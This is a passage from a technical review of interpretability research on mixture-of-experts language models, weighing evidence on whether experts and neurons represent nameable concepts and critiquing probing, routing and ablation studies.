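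The superposition score was highest in the dense network and fell as the number of experts rose. A pair of smaller networks, with 20 concepts and six dimensions, shows why experts can help. A concept could interfere with any other in the dense network, but only with others in the same expert in the network with three experts.

The mixture-of-experts networks represented concepts more cleanly partly because they stored fewer of them, roughly as many as they had dimensions. The dense network stored more and reconstructed its inputs more accurately at every setting, though the difference in accuracy shrank as the number of experts grew.

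The trend across the three mixture networks is less certain than the comparison with the dense one, because of an ambiguity in the formula:

features per dimension = (1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

Here ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the squared lengths in expert e, m is the number of dimensions per expert and k is the number of active experts. The paper describes pₑ both as the chance that expert e is used and as its average weight from the router. The chances add up to k, but the weights add up to 1, so using the weights would make the score k times too low. This wouldn't affect the network with four experts, where k is 1, but it could make the networks with 10 and 20 experts look better than they are.

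Dividing a network into experts didn't remove superposition either. In 100 larger networks with ten experts each, trained from standard random weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no concept cleanly. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean low superposition, whether or not concepts line up with neurons. In the first section's example, the two concepts tilted 45 degrees from the neurons would therefore get a perfect score, even though both neurons are polysemantic.

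### Testing one neuron at a time

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, researchers at the University of Hamburg looked for the same effect in six mixture-of-experts language models and six dense ones. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 features of computer code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit.

Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how well a few neurons can detect a concept. For a concept such as "import statement", it works as follows:

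1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which are examples of the concept.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations in one layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, record one expert's activations and discard the tokens that the router didn't send to it.
3. For each neuron, find the difference between its average activation on examples and on other tokens. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences.
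4. Train a simple classifier on those k neurons, using 75% of the tokens.
5. Score it on the other 25%.

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are correct) with recall (the share of examples that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers repeated this for seven values of k, from 1 to 64, in every layer and every expert. For each concept and each k, they reported the best result anywhere in the model.

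Experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while dense models needed more. The gap between them was largest at k = 1, and experts did better in all four concept categories.

A mixture-of-experts model also has more parameters in total than a dense model that does the same amount of computation. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers compared two models with about 7 billion parameters each. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all its parameters on every token.

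Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of its 8 experts (25%), scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 (about 6%). In their summary for general readers, the researchers conclude that the industry's move towards sparser routing is making AI more transparent.

### More chances to find a good neuron

Choosing the best result for each concept favors mixture-of-experts models because they have more components to choose from. At k = 1, the method tests one neuron in each layer of a dense model but one neuron in each expert of a mixture-of-experts model. This gives 32 results per concept for OLMo-7B and 1,024 for OLMoE.

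Some of the extra tries will do well by luck, especially since each expert's test uses fewer tokens. A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that every component in every model had a single-neuron classifier that was really right 90% of the time. If routers spread tokens evenly and each result were independent, the best observed accuracy would be about:

| Model | Tries per concept | Tokens in each test | Best accuracy by luck |
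|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 | 0.92 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 312 | 0.95 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 156 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 1.00 |

This calculation reproduces both the advantage over the dense model and the trend with routing sparsity, even though it treats every model's neurons as equally good. It overstates the effect, because real experts vary widely and only a few would have a realistic chance of the top score. But the differences to be explained are small. The published graph of the sparsity trend covers F1 scores from about 0.90 to 1.

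The method's way of picking neurons could also put the dense models at a disadvantage. It favors large differences in average activation, so it would pick a neuron that averages 50 on import statements and 40 elsewhere over one that averages 3 and 0, even though the second may be a much better detector. At k = 1, it picks only one neuron in a dense layer but 64 in an OLMoE layer.

Two changes would show how much these advantages matter. The researchers could choose the best component on one set of tokens and score it on another; the paper describes no separate set for this choice. They could also split each dense layer into groups the size of an expert and test every group. Even then, OLMoE would have about 1.05 million of these neurons and OLMo-7B about 0.35 million, because models with the same total parameters can have different numbers of neurons. Having more neurons helps someone looking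 for a dedicated one, but it doesn't make the typical neuron less polysemantic.

### Ignoring tokens that went elsewhere

The second problem is that each expert was tested only on the tokens the router sent it. This is partly reasonable, since an unselected expert contributes nothing to the model's output. But it can make a neuron look more selective than it is, because other tokens that would have activated it were routed elsewhere.

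If an expert receives 400 of the 2,500 import statements and only 44 other tokens, a classifier that always answers "import statement", without using any neuron, has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.95. On the full set of tokens, where those sent to other experts count as "no", its recall falls to 0.16 and its F1 to 0.27. The original samples were balanced, so the same classifier would have an F1 of only 0.67 on a dense layer. The paper doesn't describe rebalancing the samples after routing, and picking the best expert would favour unbalanced samples like this one.

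One control would be to keep every token and set an expert's activations to zero when the router doesn't select it. Reporting each result beside the score of a classifier that always answers yes would also help.

Even a fair score would show only that a concept is concentrated in one neuron, not that the neuron is monosemantic, that is, that it responds to nothing else. A neuron that fires for both import statements and wild boars would score very well, because wild boars rarely come up in code. The test also selects at most 58 neurons per model at k = 1, out of about a million in OLMoE.

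The advantage may still be real. Dense models improved as the classifier read more neurons, as expected if they spread concepts out. But an advantage that came from selection would also shrink at larger k, as every model approached the maximum score. The experiment is suggestive, but the size of the gap and the trend with sparsity need to be tested again with these controls.

### Labelling whole experts

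The same researchers also tried to describe whole experts, in 14 layers of three models. They measured how much an expert affected a token by multiplying the size of its output by its weight from the router. For each expert, they gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 20 snippets in which the expert had a large effect, along with the tokens the expert made more likely. Gemini wrote a one-sentence label, then used it to sort 20 more snippets, half chosen for that expert and half for other experts in the same layer.

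Most labels had an F1 above 0.8. The label for an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX scored 1, and the label for one that completes terms from role-playing games scored 0.82. A third label, about verbs of achievement and overcoming, scored only 0.18 because it was too narrow, as its expert also responded to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

These scores don't show that experts are easier to describe than parts of a dense model, because the researchers didn't label any dense layers. The snippets also came from the 40 in which each expert had its largest effects, so a label could fit those snippets and miss most of what the expert does. Lasy and colleagues found that the 20 features that best predicted whether an expert would be selected fell into about 11 unrelated clusters on average, which is hard to reconcile with each expert having a single task.

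The researchers also tested whether the labels could predict an expert's effects in new sentences. For 30 OLMoE experts, Gemini wrote sentences with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers ranked the experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target word.

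In most cases, the expert was among the top eight, but this shows only that the router selected it, since eight experts run on each token. That is still informative, because a random expert would be selected about 12.5% of the time. In the control, which used sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, less than the 87.5% expected by chance. The researchers calculated each contribution without disabling any experts, so the test doesn't show what the model would do without them.

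### Monet: a quarter of a million experts

An expert that handles many topics can't have one simple description. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *Monet* by giving each layer 262,144 very small experts.

Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet builds them from two sets of 512 halves. Any half from the first set can combine with any half from the second, which gives 512 × 512 experts. In one version, an expert's output is:

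Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Half i contains the incoming weights Uᵢ and constants bᵢ, half j contains the outgoing weights Vⱼ and constants cⱼ, and σ is a simple function like ReLU. The router scores the two sets of halves separately, then multiplies the scores of two halves to get the weight of the expert they form. If it gives half 32 a weight of 0.5 and half 49 a weight of 0.4, expert (32, 49) gets a weight of 0.2. A second version divides each expert into left and right halves.

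Some experts specialise in recognisable subjects, such as US states or chemical compounds. One responds to "Bay" in place names and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". But these are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how many of the experts a person or model could describe.

The removal experiments are more systematic. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to one of 14 academic subjects if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly for that subject as for any other. Deleting a subject's experts lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points on that subject and 0.2 points on the others. In a dense model of similar size, deleting a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on that subject and 1.1 points on the others.

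Monet was therefore more selective, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers deleted about 6% of the dense model's neurons per subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts, and larger deletions usually reduce performance on other subjects more. Monet also scored only about 35% on these questions, where guessing gives 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

The results for programming languages are clearer. In a version of Monet trained on code, deleting the experts for Python lowered the success rate on Python problems by 30.6 points and on problems in five other languages by an average of 1.1 points. The researchers didn't repeat this test on a dense model.

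Performance was slightly lower than that of a dense model. The better version with 4.1 billion parameters averaged 51.1% on eight standard tests, compared with 52.0% for a dense model with 3.8 billion. When the prompt included five worked examples, the averages were 55.0% and 56.7%. The other version scored 1.7 points below the dense model without the examples and 3.2 points below it with them.

### MoE-X: wide layers with few active neurons

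Gao and colleagues made networks easier to interpret by limiting their connections. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, limited how many neurons are active at once. They began by noting that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most activations are zero, because the unselected experts contribute nothing. But the neurons *within* a selected expert are usually all active to some degree. Their design, MoE-X, makes two changes:

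- **ReLU experts:** each expert uses ReLU, so many of its activations are exactly zero.
- **Sparsity-aware routing:** the router chooses the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons.

Routing is meant to avoid running every expert, so the router estimates how many neurons would be active in each expert from that expert's weights. It assumes the inputs to the expert's neurons follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected share of active neurons is then Φ(μ/σ), the part of the curve above zero. If μ is −1 and σ is 1, this share is 16%, or about 325 of 2,048 neurons. An expert with a mean of 0 would have about 1,024 active neurons, so the router would rank the first expert higher.

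Yang and colleagues tested the design on small models trained to predict chess moves, because a chessboard provides a list of concepts that people already use, such as "there is a white knight on f3". To measure coverage, they found the neuron that best detected each of 768 such facts and averaged the F1 scores. To measure reconstruction, they selected neurons that detected a fact with at least 95% precision and used them to reconstruct new board positions.

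| Network | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Monet (better version) | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, started from a trained dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

An ordinary mixture of experts beat both dense networks, which supports the conclusion of *The Expert Strikes Back*. The reconstruction score is better evidence than that paper's best-layer results, because the researchers chose the neurons on one set of positions and tested them on another. Most of MoE-X's further gain came from ReLU, which raised reconstruction to 0.829 without the new router. The training method also mattered, since MoE-X trained from scratch was slightly worse at reconstruction than the dense network trained for longer.

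Monet scored below the dense network on both measures, although it was designed for monosemanticity. Yang and colleagues suggest that its experts can't work independently because they share halves with one another. But Yang's team examined neurons in small chess models, while Monet's designers examined whole experts in language models, so the results don't directly conflict.

The comparison with dense networks again doesn't control for the total number of neurons. The researchers matched the number in use at any one time, at 4,096, but the ordinary mixture and MoE-X had 16,384 in total. In a preliminary experiment, a dense network with 8,192 neurons in the tested layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any network in the table. Width may therefore explain much of the benefit, and experts may be a way to add width with less computation.

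For language, the researchers chose 1,000 units at random, which avoids picking only the most interpretable ones. A language model described each unit, then used the description to identify new text that activated it. The small MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder attached to GPT-2 on this test. The medium one did better, but it was also a much larger model.

MoE-X predicted text better than GPT-2 but had more parameters, so comparing it with an ordinary mixture of experts of the same size is a fairer way to test whether its design worsens prediction. On one set of web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4 and the ordinary mixture had 18.4. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The medium MoE-X did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart, at 14.8 compared with 15.4, so the design worsened prediction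 only slightly, if at all.

### When each expert is a single neuron

Shrinking experts further doesn't guarantee that each will have a subject people can name. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a language model with 8,192 single-neuron experts. They call these experts monosemantic by construction, because each reads from one direction of activity and writes to one direction. But when they inspected the ten words each expert promoted most, they found a single clear subject, such as European capitals or small numbers, in only about 15% of experts, and judged about 65% to be moderately polysemantic.

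Experts can also represent concepts jointly. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a post about a research project that builds on Monet, gives an example. One expert alone could mean *dog*, a second alone *cat*, and both together *bird*. Each expert would take part in two concepts, and describing each expert separately would miss *bird*. The project's author says the project has not yet shown that individual experts are monosemantic.

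### Nameable neurons and human similarity judgements

These experiments are about nameable concepts, the first sense of "human-like". None tested whether a model represents as similar the things that people judge similar, or whether it divides work among its parts as the brain does. Also, most of the 58 concepts in *The Expert Strikes Back* are formal properties that a text-matching rule can find, such as whether a token contains a capital letter.

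Making neurons more nameable doesn't necessarily improve similarity alignment. The first section's network has separate neurons for cats, dogs and trucks, all of them nameable, but it treats a cat as no more like a dog than like a truck. Adding a neuron for animals, which cats and dogs would both activate, would make the network match people's judgement that cats are more like dogs, without making its neurons any more nameable.

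Routing could even group concepts in ways that conflict with human similarity judgments. Lasy and colleagues argue that a router benefits from sending unrelated topics to the same expert, because topics that rarely appear together interfere less. If it sent cats and trucks to one expert and dogs to another, comparing concepts by their active experts would make a cat look more like a truck than like a dog.

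## Do individual experts correspond to subjects a person would name?

Many people picture a mixture-of-experts model as a panel of specialists, with one expert for medicine and another for law. If this were right, the router would send medical text mostly to the medical expert, and disabling that expert would harm medical answers and little else. Researchers can test the first prediction by recording the router's choices and the second by disabling experts, which is called ablation. Almost all the evidence below comes from models whose developers never assigned subjects to experts.

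### Routing follows the model's activations

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that the router has no notion of subjects:

1. The router's score for each expert is a weighted sum of the token's activations, which are called its hidden state, h. In symbols, the scores are Ph, where P is the table of router weights.
2. The scores of two tokens therefore differ by P(h₁ − h₂). If the hidden states are close, the scores are close too, and the router will usually choose the same experts.
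3. The reverse isn't true. Some differences between hidden states don't affect the scores, so very different tokens can go to the same experts.
4. The division of work among experts therefore reflects how the model arranges its hidden states. To understand the experts, people would first have to understand that arrangement.

Suppose a hidden state has three activations, and the router uses the first as the score for expert 1 and the second as the score for expert 2. Tokens with hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (2.1, 1, 0) get almost the same scores. A token with hidden state (2, 1, 5) gets exactly the same scores as the one with (2, 1, 0), because the router does not use the third activation.

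Measurements in five models fit this account. The paper's abstract says similar hidden states are necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but step 3 means they aren't necessary.

The argument explains where specialisation comes from, but it doesn't rule out experts with nameable subjects. If a model gave all medical words similar hidden states, those words would tend to share experts. Something similar happens at a coarse level, as web pages about mathematics had different hidden states from ordinary web pages and used different experts.

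Finer comparisons were harder to interpret, because routing depended on which model wrote a solution about as much as on which problem it solved. The researchers took solutions that 60 reasoning models had written to 30 mathematics competition problems and ran the text through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the tokens. When two reasoning models solved the same problem, their lists had a Jaccard index of about 60%. The index was about the same for one model's solutions to different problems, and much higher for one model's repeated solutions to the same problem.

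This experiment can't rule out that experts specialise in mathematics, because every problem was mathematical. The 60% figure also means little by itself, since two random lists would have a Jaccard index of 60% if each contained three-quarters of the experts.

Routing can also change once a model starts generating text. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, the model used the same experts for an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon while it processed them as prompts. The experts diverged as it generated its answer to the exam question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that this model's hidden states converge at the end of a prompt because the model begins every response with similar stock phrases.

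An expert can also become specialised in whatever it happens to receive, whether or not people have a name for it. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows that when a token goes to an expert, training adjusts both the expert's incoming weights and the router's weights for that expert along the direction of the token's hidden state. Both sets of weights therefore build up a record of the same tokens. In three trained models, experts responded more strongly to tokens for which the router had given them a high score.

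Meaning affects routing. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences that used the same word in the same sense or in different senses, and also replaced words with similar or dissimilar ones. In both experiments, the overlap between the selected experts depended on meaning. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's model, where each expert is a single neuron, the sets of experts selected for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" had a Jaccard index of only 0.14 at the first routing step. But a router can distinguish two senses of a word even if no expert corresponds to a subject.

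### The same experts in every subject

If experts correspond to subjects, questions about law and chemistry should use different experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Specialization* with three models and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. They averaged the router's weights over the questions in each domain and listed the top experts in each layer. Across pairs of domains, the lists had an average Jaccard index of about 0.87. In a model that selects 8 of 64 experts, that means two domains shared seven or eight of their top eight, whereas two random lists would share one on average.

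The researchers call the core of this shared group a standing committee. To qualify, an expert had to be among the top experts in more than 80% of domains and combine a high rank with a stable one. In the layers they highlight, committees had only two to five members but received between 30% (in one layer of OLMoE) and 70% (in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite) of the router's total weight. The router repeatedly sent words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" to committee members, while it spread technical terms over many other experts. The researchers conclude that the committee handles grammar and reasoning, and that the other experts supply specialist knowledge.

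The method may exaggerate the overlap because it normally recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question, when the model is about to choose an answer, whatever the subject. The example of Wimbledon and the exam question shows that unrelated prompts can share experts at this stage and diverge later. Wang, Xu and colleagues also report supplementary results from ordinary web text, but their main figures come from exam questions.

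They also tested whether the committee was necessary by disabling it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this reduced accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to more than a third. In the worst case, only 5% of the answers the model gave were correct, although guessing would give 25%. Disabling the committee was therefore more disruptive than removing knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare this with disabling random experts, so the result doesn't show that the committee matters more than other experts.

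### Unrelated topics in one expert

Language contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Lasy and colleagues distinguish two ways experts could specialise. An expert could receive related topics, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, which would give it a subject a person could name, or it could receive unrelated ones. They call the second possibility the superposed specialisation hypothesis, by analogy with neurons that store several unrelated concepts.

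Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect that individual experts won't match subjects. One reason is that topics that rarely appear together interfere less with each other. Another is the training penalty that spreads tokens evenly across experts. If this penalty is applied to a small batch of text that is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread medical tokens over all the experts. They cite a study by Qiu and colleagues in which models trained with the penalty on small batches used the same experts for every topic. This second argument is weaker when the penalty covers a large and varied batch.

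To test whether each expert has a single subject, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find each expert's 20 most predictive features. They then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 should fall into one cluster, but on average they fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded to C/C++ preprocessor directives as well as herbs and spices.

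Twenty features spread at random over 50 equal clusters would occupy about 16.6 of them, so the experts were somewhat more coherent than chance. But the clusters may have been unequal in size, which would lower the figure expected by chance. Shuffling the features among the experts would give a better null model. Requiring a subject to fit in one cluster is also strict, since anatomy and surgery could easily fall into different clusters. Even so, few subjects would span eleven of the 50 clusters.

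If the hypothesis is right, a good description of an expert should be a list of topics. For each of an expert's most predictive features, RouterInterp gives a language model passages that activate the feature, including cases where the router chose the expert and cases where it didn't. The model combines these examples into one description of the expert. A second model then uses the description to predict which new passages the router sends to the expert. The average F1 score was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a method based on the expert's most frequent tokens. Always answering yes would have scored 0.26. The lists are informative, but they leave out much of what determines the router's choices.

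An expert could also have a distinct job without a distinct subject. Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, measured how small changes to an expert's input affect its output. In two models, the average similarity between experts on this measure was between 0 and 0.09, where 1 means identical, even though their inputs partly overlapped. This suggests that experts do different things to similar text. But untrained experts might also score close to zero, as two large tables of random numbers would, so the result needs a comparison with them.

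*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* also uses sparse autoencoder features to calculate a score called the Semantic Specialization Index. The score didn't rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models got better at predicting text, so better models won't necessarily have experts with clearer subjects.

### Paths through several layers

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that each expert handles unrelated tokens, but a path through several experts can be specific to one kind of token. A path is the sequence of experts that a token visits in successive layers.

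In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, colons took visibly different paths through the experts depending on whether they gave a variable's type in code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes. In gpt-oss-20b, the researchers followed about 10 million tokens in English, Chinese and Spanish through nine middle layers and recorded each token's highest-scoring expert in each layer. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings. One path grouped "overseas" with its Chinese equivalents, and another grouped brand names such as Adidas and McDonald.

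With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths. Dividing 10 million tokens so finely will tend to produce coherent groups whatever the method, so the researchers made a comparison. They split each hidden state into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that doesn't, like the third activation in the example above. Then they grouped tokens by each part separately and by the whole hidden state. At least 95% of the groups passed an automated check for interpretability in all three cases. The difference was in what they contained:

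| Grouping based on | Different tokens per ten samples |
|---|---|
| The part the router reads | 4.3 |
| The part the router ignores | 1.1 |
| The whole hidden state | 1.4 |

The last two methods mostly grouped repetitions of the same token. The router's part grouped different words with similar meanings, which is closer to how people use concepts. However, the researchers didn't compare paths with anything in a dense model.

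Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested whether a token's path affects what the model does with the token or is only a useful label for it. They raised the router's scores for the experts on a chosen path in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they forced colons in computer code onto the path for clock times, the share of digits in the model's output rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path.

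Forcing tokens onto paths for subjects had much less effect. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words seven times as likely as a random path did, but their total probability was still below 1%, and the generated text hardly changed. Of nine subjects, only religion and money had strong effects. Promoting the path for nature made words about religion more likely and words about nature less likely.

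The intervention was also unnaturally strong, because it gave the chosen expert about 96% of the layer's weight, while the top expert normally gets about 42%. At 42%, the religion experts still made religious words about three times as likely as in the unmodified model. At an equal share of one-eighth, the effect disappeared. The method worked poorly in other models. Religious words were 1.3 times as likely as under a random path in OLMoE, and 0.2 times as likely in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

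These results show that some paths can influence the output, but not that the model depends on them. Removing a single expert that the model had itself selected didn't reliably hurt performance on religious or clock-time text more than removing a comparable expert. Athmaram and colleagues haven't yet tested removing a whole path.

### Frequently used experts may not be important

Most of these accounts rely on which experts the router selects. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) checked whether such evidence predicts the effects of disabling an expert. They ranked experts by four statistics, including how often the router selects them and how much weight it gives them on average. At each of 200 tokens, they disabled the highest-ranked of the selected experts, then the lowest-ranked one instead. If a statistic measured importance, disabling the highest-ranked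 expert should have done more harm.

None of the four statistics reliably predicted the harm in any of the five layers tested in each of three models. Even the router's weight for the specific token predicted it only in OLMoE's last layer. Redundancy is a likely reason, because in the early and middle OLMoE layers examined, disabling seven of a token's eight experts raised the prediction loss by less than 0.09 on average.

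The audit disabled one expert at one token, so disabling a group of experts throughout a text could still matter. But the audit shows that a high routing weight isn't enough to establish what an expert contributes.

### Six families of experts in Command A+

Salomone and colleagues tested whole groups of experts by ablation. Their model, Command A+, has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion on each token. Each router selects 8 of 128 experts, and one shared expert always runs.

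The researchers first recorded how the model routed labelled text. For each of six kinds of text, they chose a family of 16 experts that the router favoured most for that kind relative to the other kinds. They registered the families and their expected roles before disabling any experts, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to fit the results. They then compared the harm from disabling each family with the harm from disabling about ten random groups of 16 experts.

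They measured harm in four ways: accuracy on tests, and how well the model predicted the wording of problems, the correct solutions, and text in each language. The main results give the harm as a rise in prediction loss:

| Family | Harm to its own kind of text | Threshold from random groups | Worst harm elsewhere | Ordinary rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
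| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Both rules require necessity and selectivity (the one-third limit), and the strict rule also accounts for measurement uncertainty. Only the Arabic family passed the strict rule. Disabling that family raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from about 8 to 49.

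Spanish passed the ordinary rule by only 0.002. It had looked selective on one collection of passages, but on Wikipedia articles, disabling its experts also harmed Arabic. When the researchers repeated the test on a full-precision version of the model, Spanish narrowly failed even the ordinary rule. (The main test used a compressed version with four-bit weights. The Arabic result was almost identical in both.)

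The Spanish family's failure is less informative than it looks. Disabling the family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, but disabling random groups could raise it by up to 0.64. The one-third rule therefore penalizes a family for some harm that disabling any 16 experts might cause. The researchers point out that the Spanish and Arabic families share two experts, but that is the number expected by chance.

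The mathematics family's result depended on the measure. The family passed the ordinary rule on prediction loss, but disabling it lowered accuracy by 16 points on a mathematics test and by 11 points on a general test. The researchers suggest that both kinds of problem require the same reasoning, whereas predicting a short answer doesn't. However, the drops amount to only about four of the 25 mathematics questions and nine of the 80 general questions.

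Code gave almost the opposite result. Disabling its family did not change accuracy on 60 programming problems, though that is too few to rule out a small effect. It did greatly increase the model's prediction loss on the wording of such problems, by 1.29. Loss on mathematical text rose by 0.62, which is nearly half as much and therefore well over the limit. The loss measurements used 80 to 150 items per category, and the accuracy tests used a single random seed.

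To check that their method could find modules, the researchers applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which others had reported separate experts for languages and tasks. They found the same separation, with Jaccard scores of 0.60 between languages and 0.19 between languages and tasks. In Command A+, the corresponding figures were 0.49 and 0.40, so its routing separated the categories much less. The reported check covers only routing, so it doesn't show that the ablation test could detect a module.

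The experts in each family may also have been poorly chosen. The paper identifies the two experts shared by Spanish and Arabic only as 30 and 86, and describes disabling a family's experts in every layer. This suggests that each family was a list of 16 expert numbers applied to every layer. But expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next. If the researchers chose families this way, each one probably contained many unrelated experts, and choosing experts separately in each layer might reveal more modules.

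The one family that passed is easy to name, but it corresponds to a language, Arabic, rather than a subject such as medicine. The researchers suggest that Arabic is easy to separate because it has its own script and vocabulary. That can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese also has both and its family failed.

### Which accounts conflict?

The studies examined different units and used different kinds of evidence:

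| Study | Unit | Evidence | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Expert Strikes Back* | Neurons and single experts | Probes and written descriptions | Experts perform narrow, nameable tasks |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Lists of experts | Mostly routing | Routing reflects hidden states |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Groups of 2–5 experts | Routing, plus ablation without a random control | The same experts dominate every subject |
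| Lasy and colleagues | Single experts | Routing | Each expert handles unrelated topics |
| Ye and colleagues | Paths | Routing | Paths group tokens by meaning |
| Athmaram and colleagues | Paths | Forced routing | Some paths change the output |
| Salomone and colleagues | Groups of 16 experts | Ablation with a random control | Only the Arabic family is clearly selective |

Many of these conclusions are compatible. A few experts could be active on most text while the others each handle a mixture of topics, and a sequence of such experts could still identify a token's meaning. Ye and colleagues, like Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, rely on the fact that a router's scores depend only on certain directions in the hidden state.

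The clearest conflict is between Lasy and colleagues and *The Expert Strikes Back*, which describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks. Both studied single experts, including some in OLMoE. When Lasy and colleagues tried the other team's method of writing descriptions of experts, it scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b, whereas most of the original scores were above 0.8. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the description was so narrow that it scored zero.

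The original scores came only from passages in which an expert had its largest effects, and always answering yes would have scored 0.67. Both teams' measurements could be right, because an expert might have its strongest effects on one narrow task and smaller effects on many others. But the broader sample of text is better evidence of what an expert does overall, and it suggests a mixture of topics.

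The evidence also conflicts on whether the most widely shared experts are essential. Disabling a few committee members in one layer severely impaired DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but disabling up to 32 of the most widely shared experts in Command A+ lowered accuracy on a general test by only about 11 points. The models may differ, or disabling any few experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite might be equally harmful. In the same DeepSeek model, Engmann and colleagues found no sign that the experts with the highest average routing weights mattered more individually. Repeating the committee test with random groups of the same size would help settle this.

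The findings also seem to conflict on language. Ye and colleagues found that routing in the middle layers depends little on which language a text is in, yet the Arabic experts in Command A+ form the clearest module anyone has found by ablation in that model. Both could be true if the Arabic experts matter mainly in the first and last layers, where Ye and colleagues found that language does affect routing. If so, disabling the Arabic experts only in the middle layers should do little harm to the model's Arabic, which could be tested.

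## Can training give modules human-recognisable roles, and what does it cost?

In models trained the usual way, most experts seem to handle a mixture of topics, and nothing in the training favours a clearer division. Two research groups have changed the training to produce one. The first group assigned each expert a role taken from neuroscience, while the second restricted each document to a limited pool of experts and let the roles emerge.

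### Four experts modelled on brain networks

The model with assigned roles is MiCRo, which AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, a paper later presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They started from an existing dense model, such as Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and made four copies of every layer. Each copy is an expert with its own attention as well as its own feedforward part. A router in each layer sends each token to one of the four:

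- **Language**, modelled on the brain's language network.
- **Logic**, modelled on the multiple-demand system, which people use for difficult tasks.
- **Social**, modelled on the network that people use to reason about other people's beliefs and feelings.
- **World**, modelled on the default mode network, which is active when people remember or imagine events.

The four copies begin identical. Training gives them their roles in three stages:

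1. **Train the experts.** The researchers collected 3,055 problems with step-by-step answers, most of them written by OpenAI's model o1. GPT-4o labelled each phrase of an answer with one of the four roles, and the phrase's tokens went to that expert.
2. **Train the router.** With the experts frozen, the router learned from the same examples which experts best predicted each token.
3. **Train everything together.** The whole model trained on 939,000 examples of instructions and responses, with no labels and nothing to keep the experts in their roles.

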